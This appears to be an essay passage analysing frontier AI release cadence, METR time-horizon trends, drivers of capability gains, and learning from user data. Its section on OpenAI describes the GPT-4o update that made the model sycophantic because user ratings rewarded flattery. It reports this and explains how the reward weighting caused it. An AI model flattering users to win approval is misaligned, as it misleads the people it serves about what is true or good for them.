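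The training also caused severe forgetting at first. When Kini and colleagues started from the finished Gemini model, its score on competitive programming problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%. They brought the score back up to 12% by starting from an earlier version of Gemini and mixing in some of its original training data. A developer that specialised a model for thousands of customers would have to manage this risk for each of them.

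Few employers have as much material as Google. If a programmer reads and hears 21,000 tokens in a working day, a firm with 100 programmers would need about 1,900 years to accumulate a trillion tokens. A smaller firm might get much of the benefit from far less data, but Kini and colleagues did not test how the gain varies with the amount of data. They also did not compare their model with an ordinary Gemini that could look up the relevant internal documents, which is cheaper for most companies.

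## Frontier models from one release to the next

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replace their main models much less often than Cursor did. Every few months, each launches a new flagship, the general-purpose model it presents as its most capable.

### Release dates since January 2025

The table lists flagship launches, with the number of days since the same developer's previous launch in parentheses. It leaves out models built only for coding, such as GPT-5.3-Codex.

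| Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 24, 2025 | GPT-4.5, February 27, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, February 5, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 (87) | o3, April 16, 2025 (48) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 (48) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 5, 2025 (75) | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 (113) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 (238) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 (111) | GPT-5.1, November 12, 2025 (97) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 19, 2026 (93) |
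| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 (73) | GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 (29) | |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 (124) | GPT-5.4, March 5, 2026 (84) | |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 1, 2026 (84) | GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 (49) | |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, limited preview, June 26, 2026 (64) | |

Anthropic's releases have sped up. The median gap between releases was 81 days up to Opus 4.6. Over the next 124 days, Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, an average of one every 41 days. The median gap from February to September 2026, when Anthropic's *Release notes* announced Fable 5.1, was between 41 and 62 days, regardless of exactly when Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 launched. Including Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model released on September 29, 2025, would lower the earlier median to 73 days, which is still longer than the later one.

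OpenAI's median gap between releases was 64 days. The median was about 73 days for gaps that ended in 2025 and 64 for those that ended in the first half of 2026, but with only seven gaps, that difference is too small to establish a trend. OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by November 18, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

Google's median gap between releases up to February 2026 was 93 days, but three gaps are too few to show whether the pace changed. During the longest gap, Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June 2025 without changing its version number.

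### New versions without new lessons from users

Even with a release every two months, a user's correction can take longer than that to reach a released model. With Anthropic's development time of 18 to 24 months and a release every two months, nine to twelve models would be in development at once. The cycle time from correction to release depends on how late in development a correction can still be included.

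A new version can also be better informed without learning anything from its users. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model that followed Fable 5. A developer can update a model with recent public text, so the model could know about a new software library that no user had ever mentioned.

Some new model names mark a change in price or access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also introduced a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI promoted as performing competitively with GPT-5.5 at half the cost. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use.

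### How much ability changes in three months

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability in human working time. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

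The curve has the form

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With k = 1 and a time horizon of two hours, a model would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

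Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth over one quarter is therefore

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.78

or 78%. Public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If the trend continued, the best model three months later would reach about 48 hours. Over OpenAI's median gap of 64 days, the same rate gives growth of about 50% per release.

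METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for earlier periods.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 38% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 62% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | Just over 100% |
| Reported in November 2026 | About 110 days | 78% |

Progress is clearly faster than the long-run average, but these figures don't show that it sped up again during 2026. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, and its choice of tasks affects the result. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

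The trend is a poor guide to any single release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours, with Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later and had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Taken literally, these figures imply that the horizon was doubling every 58 days. But the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been close to nothing or more than tenfold. Archaeologists have the same problem with short intervals, where measurement errors can look like rapid change.

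The doubling time seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

Equal percentage increases in time horizon also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

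METR's time horizons are a limited measure of how fast fleets learn, mainly because METR designs its tasks to need no local knowledge. Each task is self-contained, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. A model's time horizon could double every quarter without the model gaining any information about how Patel's audience likes its clips.

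Results from real workplaces look much weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that forecasters infer from the same models' benchmark scores. At a success rate of 80%, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. The 78% is thus probably too high for office work in general, though it is a fair estimate for well-defined software tasks.

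### What drives the gains

A model can improve between releases because its developer used more computing power, found better algorithms, gave it more practice in simulated tasks, bought more expert data or trained it on what users did. Each of these raises time horizons, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much of the improvement came from use.

The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures of ability, which focus on programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both fields, so a developer can have the model practise on millions of problems with no users involved. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not recently trained for that setup, though the test has few older results for comparison. The pattern fits simulated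 practice better than learning from users, whose requests cover far more than code and equations.

Patel also gives most of the credit to data that developers make or buy. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. The developer uses computing power to generate many attempts, keeps those that pass a check and trains the model to repeat them. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so developers also need the expert examples they buy.

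As evidence, Patel points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can collect data from a leading model by asking it questions, but can't extract the training tricks that way. If the tricks had driven most of the progress, he argues, catching up would be harder. The short lag is also evidence against learning from users as the main cause, because the developers of open models mostly have far fewer users. Neither inference is secure, though, because open developers can discover or read about many of the same tricks, and a model trained on a leading model's answers inherits whatever the leading model learned from its users.

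The most detailed outside study of why models are improving covers only Anthropic, whose research METR spent 11 weeks examining between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI systems that helped with the research. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on the choice of benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

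The 80% applies only to the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the added 1, or 40% of current progress. Even that may be too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster will also buy more computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

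progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Doubling the pace of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour if only labour increased, or twice as much of both labour and computing. After allowing for the extra computing, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. By the same arithmetic, AI accounts for less than a quarter of current progress.

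AI that helps with research is also different from a fleet that learns from its users, because a model can write an engineer's code all day without that work changing its weights. Both sides of this dispute could be right about the acceleration without our knowing how much users contributed.

Public releases may also give a misleading picture of the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, in otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The same motive would apply to figures on what a company gains from its users'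 data.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about user ratings

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes user ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models' behaviour. Its longer follow-up in May 2025 lists the other main signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, but not the weight of each signal or the number of ratings.

OpenAI probably knows more than it has published about which changes to its models cause which effects. For an ordinary update, it often tests many small changes separately before combining them into one model, so it can see what each one adds. But these tests may not show how the changes will behave together. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic combined changes to feedback, memory and data freshness that had each looked beneficial alone.

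OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count a quarter as much as the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, 0.925 to 0.825, but if the same ratings count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3.

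Models also readily learn flattery from pooled user feedback. Averaging dilutes what only a few users teach, but people of all kinds tend to like agreement, whatever the subject. Feedback from more users would have made this signal clearer without making it a better guide to what was good for them.

The checks before release missed the problem partly because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a new version had to pass, although its researchers were working on related issues such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI noticed the problem only by monitoring early use, including users' feedback, and began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

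OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it still had the old weights. Restoring them taught the model nothing and removed any improvements the update had made. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That last change would improve the signal but delay it, since nobody can measure long-term satisfaction on the day of a conversation.

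### Mythos and the cost of waiting

A developer can also choose not to release a finished model. In Patel's example, Anthropic's Mythos, the wait ran from February to June 2026. Nolan (2026) confirms the end date in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, and reports that Fable 5 was released on June 9 and that Anthropic had at first considered the model too dangerous to release. If internal use began in late February, the wait was about three and a half months.

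But some outsiders had access to the model before June, and the June release was a newer version. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 updated an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which a strictly limited group had been using since early April. Anthropic could therefore learn from its own staff from the start and from some customers after about six weeks, at least where its terms allowed. Staff have far fewer sessions than the public, but they are experts who can explain what went wrong.

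Release didn't give Fable 5 every kind of experience either. Anthropic designed it to pass queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so public use would teach Fable 5 little about those topics. Anthropic also had to interrupt access to Fable 5 after the launch and later restored it with updated cybersecurity safeguards, as Smol AI reported.

With today's fixed weights, a developer that waits three and a half months to release a model probably loses little learning, because the wait is only slightly longer than one quarterly retraining cycle. If models learned continuously from use, the loss would depend on the type of lesson. A late developer could catch up on common problems within days, since they would come up thousands of times a day across a large fleet. It would have more trouble with skills that build on one another. A competitor that updated its model every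 week would complete 15 rounds during the wait, more than the minimum of 12.5 in the earlier example of a 100-stage task. The late developer could not make up those rounds just by running more copies.

It might also have fewer customers left to learn from. Patel expects that a model that had learned a company's ways would be hard to replace, because switching would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience there and training a new one. Today a programmer can start a project with one AI company's model and finish it with another's.

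Waiting also gives developers and outside testers time to test a model. OpenAI says it spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol and strengthening its safeguards before the limited preview. METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and its list from May 2026 had no results yet for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. But some faults become clear only when many people use a model, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did.
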